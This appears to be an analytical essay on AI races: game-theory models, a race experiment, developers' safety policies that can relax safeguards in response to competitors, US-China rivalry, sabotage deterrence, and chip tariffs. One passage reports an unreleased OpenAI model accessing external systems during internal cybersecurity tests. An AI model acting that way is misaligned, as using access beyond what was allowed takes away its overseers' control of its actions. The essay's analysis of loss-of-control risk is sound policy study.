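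*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) presents a later version that places the developers in a network. When a few developers have many competitors and most have only a few, unsafe work is less common and fewer rules are needed. Arranging the developers in a regular grid, where each has the same number of competitors, makes almost no difference. The first result is only mildly reassuring about frontier AI, because the handful of leading companies all compete with one another.

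### An experiment with paid players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied this kind of race through a game played by pairs of people recruited online. Each participant played a company developing a technology and could see both players' progress. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Unsafe choices also earned a larger immediate payoff: 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe opponent, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split them.

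Only a player who won or tied could have a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Over nine rounds, the expected length of a game, two players who always chose safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose unsafe could expect 61 units each at 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

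Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected that people would play safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that each person's taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. People often played unsafe in all the groups, and about equally often at 60% and 90%. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, seems to have played unsafe more than the other two, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite result.

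The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest was that people followed their opponents. After an opponent's unsafe move, the odds that a participant would choose unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the analysis. Part of the increase may be because some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. When the analysis allows for this, the ratio falls to 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

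The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). Participants who had just played unsafe were slightly more likely to do so again if they were ahead. The researchers found these patterns after their predictions failed, and searching a data set in this way often turns up something by chance, so a new experiment should test them.

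Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population whose members imitate successful strategies in this game. When selection for success was fairly strong, always playing unsafe did best at the 10% maximum. At 60%, the best strategy was to open unsafely and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it was to open safely and then copy. Two players who open safely and copy each other never start taking risks, so the first move may matter a lot.

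The experiment had no group without rivals for comparison, so it cannot show that rivalry makes people less careful. It is also a poor guide to how people would behave if they risked a shared catastrophe. A careful player who lost the race kept all of their earnings, however reckless the winner had been, whereas a catastrophe would hurt the careful loser too. People might take fewer risks if a mistake would harm others, or they might reason, as Tan's countries do, that holding back gives no protection if the rival goes ahead anyway. The experiment did not test which of these would happen. Losing a small payment is also very different from losing a company or a country.

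### Role-playing the race

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game in which people play the leaders of governments and technology companies as AI becomes more powerful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators learned from 43 games, played over almost 200 hours between 2020 and 2024. The companies generally ended up racing. Their players emphasised safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority inside the company. Players usually cooperated only after a government nationalised the companies or formed a partnership with them. Deception was common even when players had agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety.

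These lessons come from the recollections of three facilitators, who helped create the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. The rules put the players in something like a race from the start, so the games cannot show how often real companies neglect safety. But they suggest that people trying to win can still neglect safety just after hearing a good deal about the dangers, and that a company's assurances to a government are weak evidence of what it does internally.

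### Rivals in companies' safety policies

Outsiders can seldom see how thoroughly a company tests its models. In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. That fits the theory that rivalry makes developers less careful, but OpenAI was also automating more of its tests, so the shorter reviews may not have been less careful.

More recently, critics argued that OpenAI had not applied misalignment safeguards that its own policy required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that can also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it has no robust way to measure. Zvi and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was clear. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that no independent body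 can settle such a dispute before a company releases the model. But a company can break its rules through carelessness or confusion, so a case like this is weak evidence about the role of competition.

The policies are better evidence, because some of them name competitors as a reason to relax safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing the most serious risks from its models. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future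 of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to those risks.

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, assessed risk relative to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication. Some did so only faintly. Amazon, for example, considers whether a model helps an attacker more than "existing tools" do, which might include other models. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but removed the sentence in September. It kept a provision that lets it adjust the security of a model that is no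 more capable than less secure public models.

The companies mainly argue that blocking a model from helping with a weapon may protect very few people if anyone can get the same help from an equally capable model. Williams and colleagues add that companies may also worry about the cost of stricter safeguards, although none of the frameworks lists this as a reason.

To justify weakening its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker, a company must establish that the competitor's model is as capable as its own and that its safeguards really are weaker. This is difficult because companies struggle to measure even their own models and keep some safeguards secret. A company that misjudges its rival could weaken its own safeguards in response to a danger that does not exist. Even if the competitor's model is unprotected, some harms grow with the number of people who use unprotected models. A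 second unprotected model might also have different strengths, and someone could combine the two to do more damage than either allows alone.

Williams and colleagues fear that standards could slip gradually. If each of five companies accepts a one-percentage-point increase in risk because it seems too small to matter, the total can rise by about five points, and each company may then use the new total as its starting point. One careless release could also lead several companies to relax their safeguards at once. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade its regulator to accept lower standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. An AI company with a clause that lets it lower its standards in response to a competitor can often make that decision itself.

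These clauses are permissions that a company may never use. OpenAI's conditions would also stop it from lowering its standards as far as a careless rival. Even so, the clauses contain the same mechanism as the models, because one developer's lack of care gives the next a reason to be less careful.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's history especially weakens the hope that good intentions will be enough, because the company had presented itself as unusually cautious. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy included a commitment to pause. According to Semafor, the company would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe.

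The 2023 version of Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024. If another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, while urging the US government to regulate.

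In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general pledge to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped while the others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that had stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

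Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the change besides competition. It wrote that tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act, and that the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for a single company to implement. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The unclear tests and the hackers would have been problems even for a company with no competitors.

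Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. For a model that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, its promises to delay depend on the competition:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
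- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety case, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it can.

Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, although Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. In Armstrong's model, a leader also has the least room to take precautions when its lead is small. Unlike the model, the policy allows for a group of companies that each stay careful because they can see that the others are careful.

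In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi read the change as Anthropic giving up hard barriers to releasing its models and relying instead on arguments that it found reasonable itself. He still preferred an open change to quietly breaking the old promise. Breaking a promise to pause would be worse than openly declining to make one, but the old pledge could have given other companies some reason to expect restraint if they believed it, and the new policy gives them less.

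### When care pays

Competition can also reward a company for being careful. Williams and colleagues say that customers, business partners and skilled staff may prefer a company they trust, that acting early gives a company more influence over later regulation, and that a good record limits reputational damage after an accident. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies would copy one another's safeguards. It reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies later introduced filters to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic is describing its own influence, but its rivals did publish those frameworks. Companies later added the clauses about competitors to some of them.

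A company may slow its research even in the middle of a race. In August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests, the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it also tightened the controls on its research systems and began preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI paused the run after something had gone wrong, and a policy to prevent catastrophe requires companies to stop beforehand.

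In the model by Han and colleagues, customers can make safe development more profitable than unsafe development if they discover unsafe work often enough and refuse the product. In the main example, a safe developer facing an unsafe one earns 0.6 per round if customers never discover unsafe work, and would earn 2 by being unsafe as well. If customers discover it half the time, the safe developer earns 1.8 and would earn only 1.5 by switching to unsafe work, even before counting the risk of a setback.

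That works only while developers care about their customers. In the same example, the final prize of 10,000 is worth 100 a round in a short race of 100 rounds, compared with 4 a round from customers. A developer therefore has good reason to upset its customers if that helps it finish first. If this is right, the market will encourage safety while AI companies expect many more years of ordinary sales, but will do so much less if they come to believe that a decisive advance is near.

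Legal liability can also make companies more careful, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent harm that its customers would never notice. Han and colleagues conclude that holding unsafe developers responsible for bad outcomes limits unsafe work, at least in a long race. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, and the damage from a catastrophe could be thousands of times greater. After the worst catastrophes, there might be no courts or customers left. Customers and courts therefore give companies good reasons to prevent frequent, visible failures, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but much weaker reasons to spend months reducing a small chance of losing control of their AI.

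## Whether the United States and China are racing, and how rivalry could lead to conflict

In Tan's model, two countries both want to deploy AGI first, and each knows that the other does. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete in roughly that way. It is harder to tell whether the American and Chinese governments do, partly because people who talk about a race between them often confuse three claims. The first is that the two countries compete in AI for customers, military strength and influence. The second is that both are trying to be first to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The third is that each government believes the other is trying to build it first, which could produce a race even if both are wrong.

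Hardly anyone denies that the United States and China compete. According to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), both governments expect the country with the most powerful AI to set global standards and to win economically and militarily in the coming decades. But countries can compete over sales and factories for years without either risking everyone's survival. The worst results in the models depend on a race to superintelligence, or at least on a widespread belief that one is under way.

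### American aims

*Winning the Race*, the Trump administration's 2025 plan, opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Trump has since announced that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this line alongside a congressional commission's call for a new Manhattan Project.

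American officials have meant different things by winning the AI race. Some of President Biden's advisers thought that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, who then led AI policy, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, according to Transformer, in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The administration has also let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues see this as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved like a government in a race. The drive for superintelligence is easier to find in American companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks and governance of frontier AI, contrasts them with China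 in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

### Chinese aims

Chinese government plans are mostly about using AI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI in manufacturing, health care, science, education and government services, and that AGI is not their goal. He said that they and the industry as a whole are running several other races: to make models cheaper to run, to get more people using them and to build AI into robots and vehicles. AI Plus, the government's most detailed AI programme, contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

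The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is harder to interpret. VandeHei counts 52 mentions of AI in it, about five times as many as five years earlier. One passage promises to explore ways of developing 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or just general-purpose AI. ChinaTalk, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that "general-purpose AI" was a safe reading in 2017 but no longer is, because the new plan treats this goal separately from general-purpose large models. Transformer considers the wording cautious and a sign that the government has not committed to any approach. Both could be right, since a government can decide to keep the option of AGI open without funding a rush to build it.

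At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called AI a new engine of world economic growth and said its development should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo, according to *联播+丨面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026) on the state broadcaster's website. He also called for AI to remain under human control at all times and criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security to cover AI, according to Yuan's *习言道｜人工智能向何处去？* (2026) for the China News Service. A speech to foreign guests is weak evidence of what a government would do in secret, but this one is consistent with the published plans.

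VandeHei wrote in September that the Chinese leadership worried about AI turning against the regime, not about AI ending humanity. In November an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China scholar Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, but it weakens the argument that nobody senior in Beijing has thought about superintelligence. Still, people who take superintelligence seriously may be as likely to want to avoid it as to build it first.

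### Chinese developers

Several Chinese companies openly want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors that the company puts AGI ahead of maximum profit, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026). He expected AI that can keep learning to take over more human work, then speed up AI research itself, with progress in robots coming only afterwards, the Hong Kong Economic Journal reported in *DeepSeek丨梁文鋒:公司長期目標是做AGI 不追求利潤最大化*. The government, by contrast, already makes robots a priority. Liang's remarks come from a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not officially confirmed, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026).

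Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, considers AI that improves its own development a critical path to AGI that also brings new risks for human oversight, according to Li (2026) in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*. In September he wrote that an agent running on the company's GLM-5.3 model had done most of the work of moving another model onto Chinese chips, which took two weeks and raised the model's output 3.2 times. He thought full self-improvement was still far off but that a first loop was already running, as Lü (2026) reported in *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现*. That month, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a report that sets out a five-stage route to AI that improves without people, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026).

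These ambitions need not include superintelligence. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not what might come after it. ChinaTalk likewise finds that Chinese scientists picture AI self-improvement differently from Silicon Valley, where many expect a rapid, software-driven intelligence explosion.

### Spending

American companies spend far more than Chinese ones. Chan told the committee that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years. The four American companies would spend an average of about $160 billion each that year, roughly nine times Alibaba's annual average of about $18 billion.

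People who doubt that China is racing often cite this gap, which would be better evidence if Chinese companies could spend more and chose not to. Chan attributes their focus on efficiency partly to government policy and partly to a shortage of chips and capital, and Liang called computing power DeepSeek's biggest constraint. A company that cannot buy enough chips will look unhurried even if it wants to race. The government's behaviour is more informative, because it could concentrate the country's chips in a single project, and Transformer reports no concerted move to do so. Chan finds that the closest thing China has to a Manhattan Project is its effort to make its own chips.

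On this evidence, the two countries clearly compete and some Chinese companies are trying to reach AGI, but nobody has shown that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first. That gives some support to Ruthenis, who welcomed a slower American industry because China seemed content to follow. However, companies held back by a lack of chips might try to lead if they had more, so China might not stay content to follow under a policy that slowed the United States and left China with more chips.

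### A race that brings itself about

Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's article, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, describes how companies used the story. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. OpenAI's comments on the 2025 plan mentioned China more than 30 times,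 in support of requests ranging from faster data centre construction to looser copyright rules.

A company's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false. Companies also have interests on both sides, since Nvidia would sell more chips if US officials worried less about China. Transformer discloses that its main funder also backed research groups that shaped Biden's chip restrictions, which its article criticises. But because of the lobbying, how often Americans hear about the race is poor evidence that it exists.

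The story could still come true. If American officials believe that China is racing, they may restrict its access to technology and announce their intent to dominate. Chinese officials may then conclude that the United States wants a decisive advantage and put more into AGI, and Americans will see their fears confirmed. Parts of this sequence have happened. Chan says that American restrictions sent "shockwaves" through the Chinese state and made self-sufficiency in chips a priority. A Chinese participant at a Shanghai meeting in 2025 said that the opening line of the American plan made life very hard for those in China who were arguing for safety rules. By September 2026, some Chinese commentators even saw both sides of an American debate about slowing down AI as attempts to contain China, according to Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state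 outlet's summary of a Chinese state newspaper. Nobody has shown that American talk caused China to pursue AGI, which is the remaining step. Chinese companies had commercial and scientific reasons to pursue it anyway.

The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues shows roughly how confident a country must be that its rival is accelerating before it should accelerate too. Suppose again that a country gains 20 by accelerating, this time whatever its rival does. If the shared danger means a loss of 40, the country should accelerate only if it thinks the chance that its rival is already doing so is above 50%. Otherwise it is too likely to be the one that creates the danger. If the loss is 200, the threshold is 90%. Two governments that would both prefer a normal pace can therefore end up racing because each overestimates the other's ambition. Exaggeration matters most when they think the danger is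 modest, because the threshold is then lower.

People who favour racing can reply that if the US waits for proof of a rival's intent, it may respond too late, because a government can change its mind in a week while chip factories and power stations take years to build. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who called in 2024 for a trillion-dollar American build-out, predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would come to see the importance of AGI, so people who share his view find little reassurance in its present plans. A reply to the sceptics, published in The Wire China, also says it is a misconception to infer from Beijing's focus on the economy that it does not take AGI seriously.

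This is a good reason to watch China closely and protect American models from theft, but a weaker reason to accelerate now. A rapid Chinese push for superintelligence would probably need a large concentration of chips and electricity, which would give some warning, and waiting is less risky for a country with far more compute. The argument against waiting is stronger for China, because it has less compute and its officials can read American declarations about dominance instead of having to guess at American intentions.

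### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that a US-China race would carry a "triple risk": the United States could lose, the race could provoke a war that might turn nuclear, or humanity could lose control of AI.

The most obvious danger of racing is losing, though a supporter of racing can answer that a country that stays out will certainly not win. How bad losing would be depends on whether the winner's advantage lasts. An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, casts doubt on this. It predicts that Chinese labs would follow closely behind an American superintelligence, and points out that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. If that is right, second place is tolerable, and there is less reason to run large risks to avoid it.

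Fear and miscalculation could both lead to war. Faster military AI leaves less time to think in a crisis, and a country that is falling behind might let computers decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Spies cannot count AI capability the way they count aircraft and missiles, so two governments might both expect to win a war. Some analysts worry that superintelligence could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a reliable missile defence, leaving a nuclear power unable to retaliate. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do this. But the fear of losing the ability to retaliate might be enough to make a government launch a nuclear attack early.

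Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control potentially the worst of the three. A race leaves less time to solve alignment and lets the least cautious competitor decide when to release a system. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 40%. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more.

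The three dangers are probably not all greatest at the same time. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction have little reason to start a war over it but are likely to be careless about controlling it. Leaders who believe in it may take more care but also be readier to attack. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing any alignment solution with rivals, which would help in either case. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about its locks against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental launch by either side would have hurt both.

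### Why a state might attack first

Suppose a government believes that its rival will soon have superintelligence and that this will let the rival disarm it. A deal would be better for both than a fight. The rival could promise to share the benefits and never use its AI for conquest, but nobody could enforce this once the rival was dominant. The rival may have no hostile plans, but it can't prove what it will want later. The threatened government can still act now, while the two are nearly equal, but it will lose that chance when the rival's project succeeds, which could happen within months if AI speeds up AI research.

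How far the government goes depends on how much it fears permanent domination by its rival. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it counts domination as a loss of 100 and nuclear war as a loss of 400. A cyberattack halves the chance of domination but brings retaliation, a loss of 5. A missile strike ends the rival's project but carries a 10% risk of nuclear war, an expected loss of 40. The government does best to wait if it puts the chance of domination below 10%, to use the cyberattack between 10% and 70%, and to use the missiles above 70%. With any similar set of numbers, growing fear makes more violent choices look reasonable. The rival can work this out too, which gives it a reason to hide its project, hurry, or attack first.

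In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman call a race to superintelligence self-defeating. The belief that the winner would gain a decisive advantage makes racing attractive, but it also gives the loser a reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's plan for an American victory seems to assume that China would let it happen.

They also give reasons to doubt that anyone would attack. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, cyberattacks might not stop a large programme, and it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear power over what looks like ordinary computing. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Officials may also be becoming less sceptical, as the *Qiushi* article suggests.

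A war might instead begin over Taiwan, even if no one believed in superintelligence. Beijing claims the island, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. In *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, Rhodium Group warns that as the United States takes harsher measures against Chinese AI, a cornered China will look for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to create stability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time, was a surprising co-author because weeks earlier he had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". The three warned that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative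 was falling behind.

Hendrycks and his co-authors called their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this proposal, if one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin by spying, then corrupt training runs or hack power supplies, and bomb data centres as a last resort. A state that expects this has little to gain from trying. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought the great powers already had much of this ability. They wanted governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

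The main objection is that nobody can reliably tell when to act. Nuclear retaliation can wait until after an attack, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, and a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one serving customers. Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. For example, if 5% of suspicious projects are dangerous, and spies correctly flag 90% of those but also wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones, about two-thirds of the flagged projects are harmless.

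The threshold is also unclear. The obvious candidate is when AI begins to improve itself without people, but that may happen gradually. Z.ai's agent did most of a two-week engineering job that helps the company build its next model. Few people would call that a bid for world domination, but a series of such steps could lead to one, and two governments could easily disagree about which step went too far. A state could therefore start a war over a harmless step, or act only after deterrence has failed.

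Defenders can answer that a vague threshold might make both sides stay well short of it. That argument applies better to a cautious government than to several competing companies that may not know what a foreign military would regard as an attempt at domination. Sabotage might also fail if a developer has copies of its model in several places. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the strategy would work in their 2025 essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Better spying would make the threat more credible, but spies who can follow a project that closely might also be able to steal the model. A country that expects to have its own copy soon has much less reason to attack.

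## How chip tariffs change the cost of computing power

How much a tariff raises the cost of compute depends on which products it covers, who ends up paying it and whether buyers can avoid it. US tariffs have so far added little to the cost of data centres, because the government has exempted most of the computers that go into them. The wider tariff that the Trump administration has been preparing since the summer of 2026 could add much more.

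### From the chip factory to the data centre

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK hynix, supply much of the memory. Factories in Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere build the chips into servers, the computers used in data centres. In 2025 the United States imported $86 billion of servers from Taiwan and $80 billion from Mexico, according to *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. About 80% of the chips that the United States imports arrive inside other products, so a tariff only on chips imported on their own would not cover most of the hardware used for AI.

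The US customs service collects the tariff when a finished server enters the United States for use or sale, not when TSMC delivers the chip to Nvidia or when the chip travels from Taiwan to a factory in Mexico. The importer pays first, whether that is the server maker, a distributor or the cloud company that will run the machine. The tariff is a percentage of the server's declared value, which includes the profits of Nvidia and the other suppliers as well as the cost of making the parts.

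The importer may not bear the cost in the end. Suppose a cloud company imports a server for $1 million and pays a 25% tariff of $250,000. It can accept a lower profit or charge more rent to the AI developer that uses the server, and the developer can then charge its own customers more. The rent would probably rise by less than 25%, because it also covers electricity, buildings and staff. Nvidia and the server maker could bear the cost instead by lowering their prices. If the server's price falls to $800,000, the tariff is $200,000 and the cloud company pays $1 million in total, the same as before the tariff.

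### The tariff of January 2026

President Trump imposed the current chip tariff under Section 232, a law that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. His proclamation of 14 January 2026, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips and on products that contain them. It exempts chips for use in the United States in data centres, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civilian industry or the public sector.

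Even without these exemptions, the tariff would be narrow, and in practice it works mainly as a charge on sales to China. The law firm White & Case explains in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* that a chip is covered only if its processing performance and memory speed fall within one of two small ranges. The firm concludes that these ranges fit Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which Trump had agreed to let the companies sell to China if the US government received 25% of the sales. Under the new export rules, an independent laboratory in the United States must test these chips before they go to China, so they have to enter the country first, and the government collects its 25% when they do. Importers can often reclaim a tariff when they re-export goods, but the proclamation rules this out.

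Hsiao, a journalist at the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes, reported in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (2026) that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the United States in the first half of 2026 with little or no tariff paid. At 25%, the tariff would have been about $36 billion. Hsiao attributes this to the data centre exemption, but many of these machines probably also escaped the tariff because it covers only chips within narrow performance ranges. Faster chips are not taxed, whatever their use. Ending the exemption alone would therefore extend the tariff only to data centres that still buy chips like the H200. To tax the whole AI buildout, the government would also have to extend the tariff to more chips.

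Data centres had a similar exemption from the tariffs of 2025. *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom* estimated that, without it, computer importers would have paid an extra $8.9 billion to $19.2 billion that year by the time the paper was written, depending on which rates applied. American AI companies have therefore paid almost no tariffs on their main equipment, so their rapid growth since spring 2025 is little evidence of how they would respond if they had to pay them.

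Data centre builders do pay some other tariffs. CSIS says that 50% tariffs on steel, aluminium and copper raise the cost of a data centre's structure and some of its cooling equipment, but do not apply to circuit boards for AI chips, server racks or networking gear. In July 2026 the administration also imposed tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on goods from many Asian countries, saying their governments do too little to keep out imports made with forced labour, as Hsiao reported in *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs* (2026). These replaced the 2025 country tariffs, which had lost their legal basis. Taiwan's rate is 10%, and the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research expected little effect on advanced chipmaking, according to TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026).

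### Plans for a wider tariff

The January proclamation also described a second phase, in which the government would put a "significant" tariff on chips in general and offer relief to companies that invest in American production. It required the commerce secretary to report on the market for data centre chips by 1 July, so the president could decide whether to change the tariff. The government had not published that report by late August, as Stan (2026) noted in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*.

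By then the administration was reportedly developing a second-phase tariff that would cover servers and might drop the data centre exemption, according to *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), an article by the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA). In early September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said a broad chip tariff was coming but would exempt companies that committed to manufacturing in the United States, Law360 reported in *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

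On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed a separate set of tariffs under Section 301, a law against unfair foreign trade practices. The office had concluded that 14 economies have too much manufacturing capacity and that this harms American commerce (USTR, 2026). The tariffs would be at most 15% for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan and 20% for most Chinese goods, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). The office has not yet reached a finding on Mexico. None of these tariffs is in force, and the public can comment until 5 January 2027.

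The tariff proposal for Taiwan would spare most AI hardware. 羅 (2026) reported in *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* that servers, processors, network switches and chips would be exempt, but power supplies, batteries and fans that arrive separately would be exempt only if they are for aircraft. A company that assembles servers in the United States from Taiwanese parts could therefore pay a tariff that it would avoid by importing the finished server, which would discourage the manufacturing the administration wants to bring back to the United States.

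On 4 December Trump threatened foreign companies with tariffs of 100%, 200% or 300%, depending on the industry, if they sell to Americans without building factories in the United States. He said a company's tariff would end once its American factory started production, according to 蕃新聞's *川普再祭300％關稅威脅！不赴美設廠就課重稅 韓國半導體業首當其衝* (2026). Two days later, Lee (2026) still described threats and proposals in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*. The January tariff and its data centre exemption remained in force.

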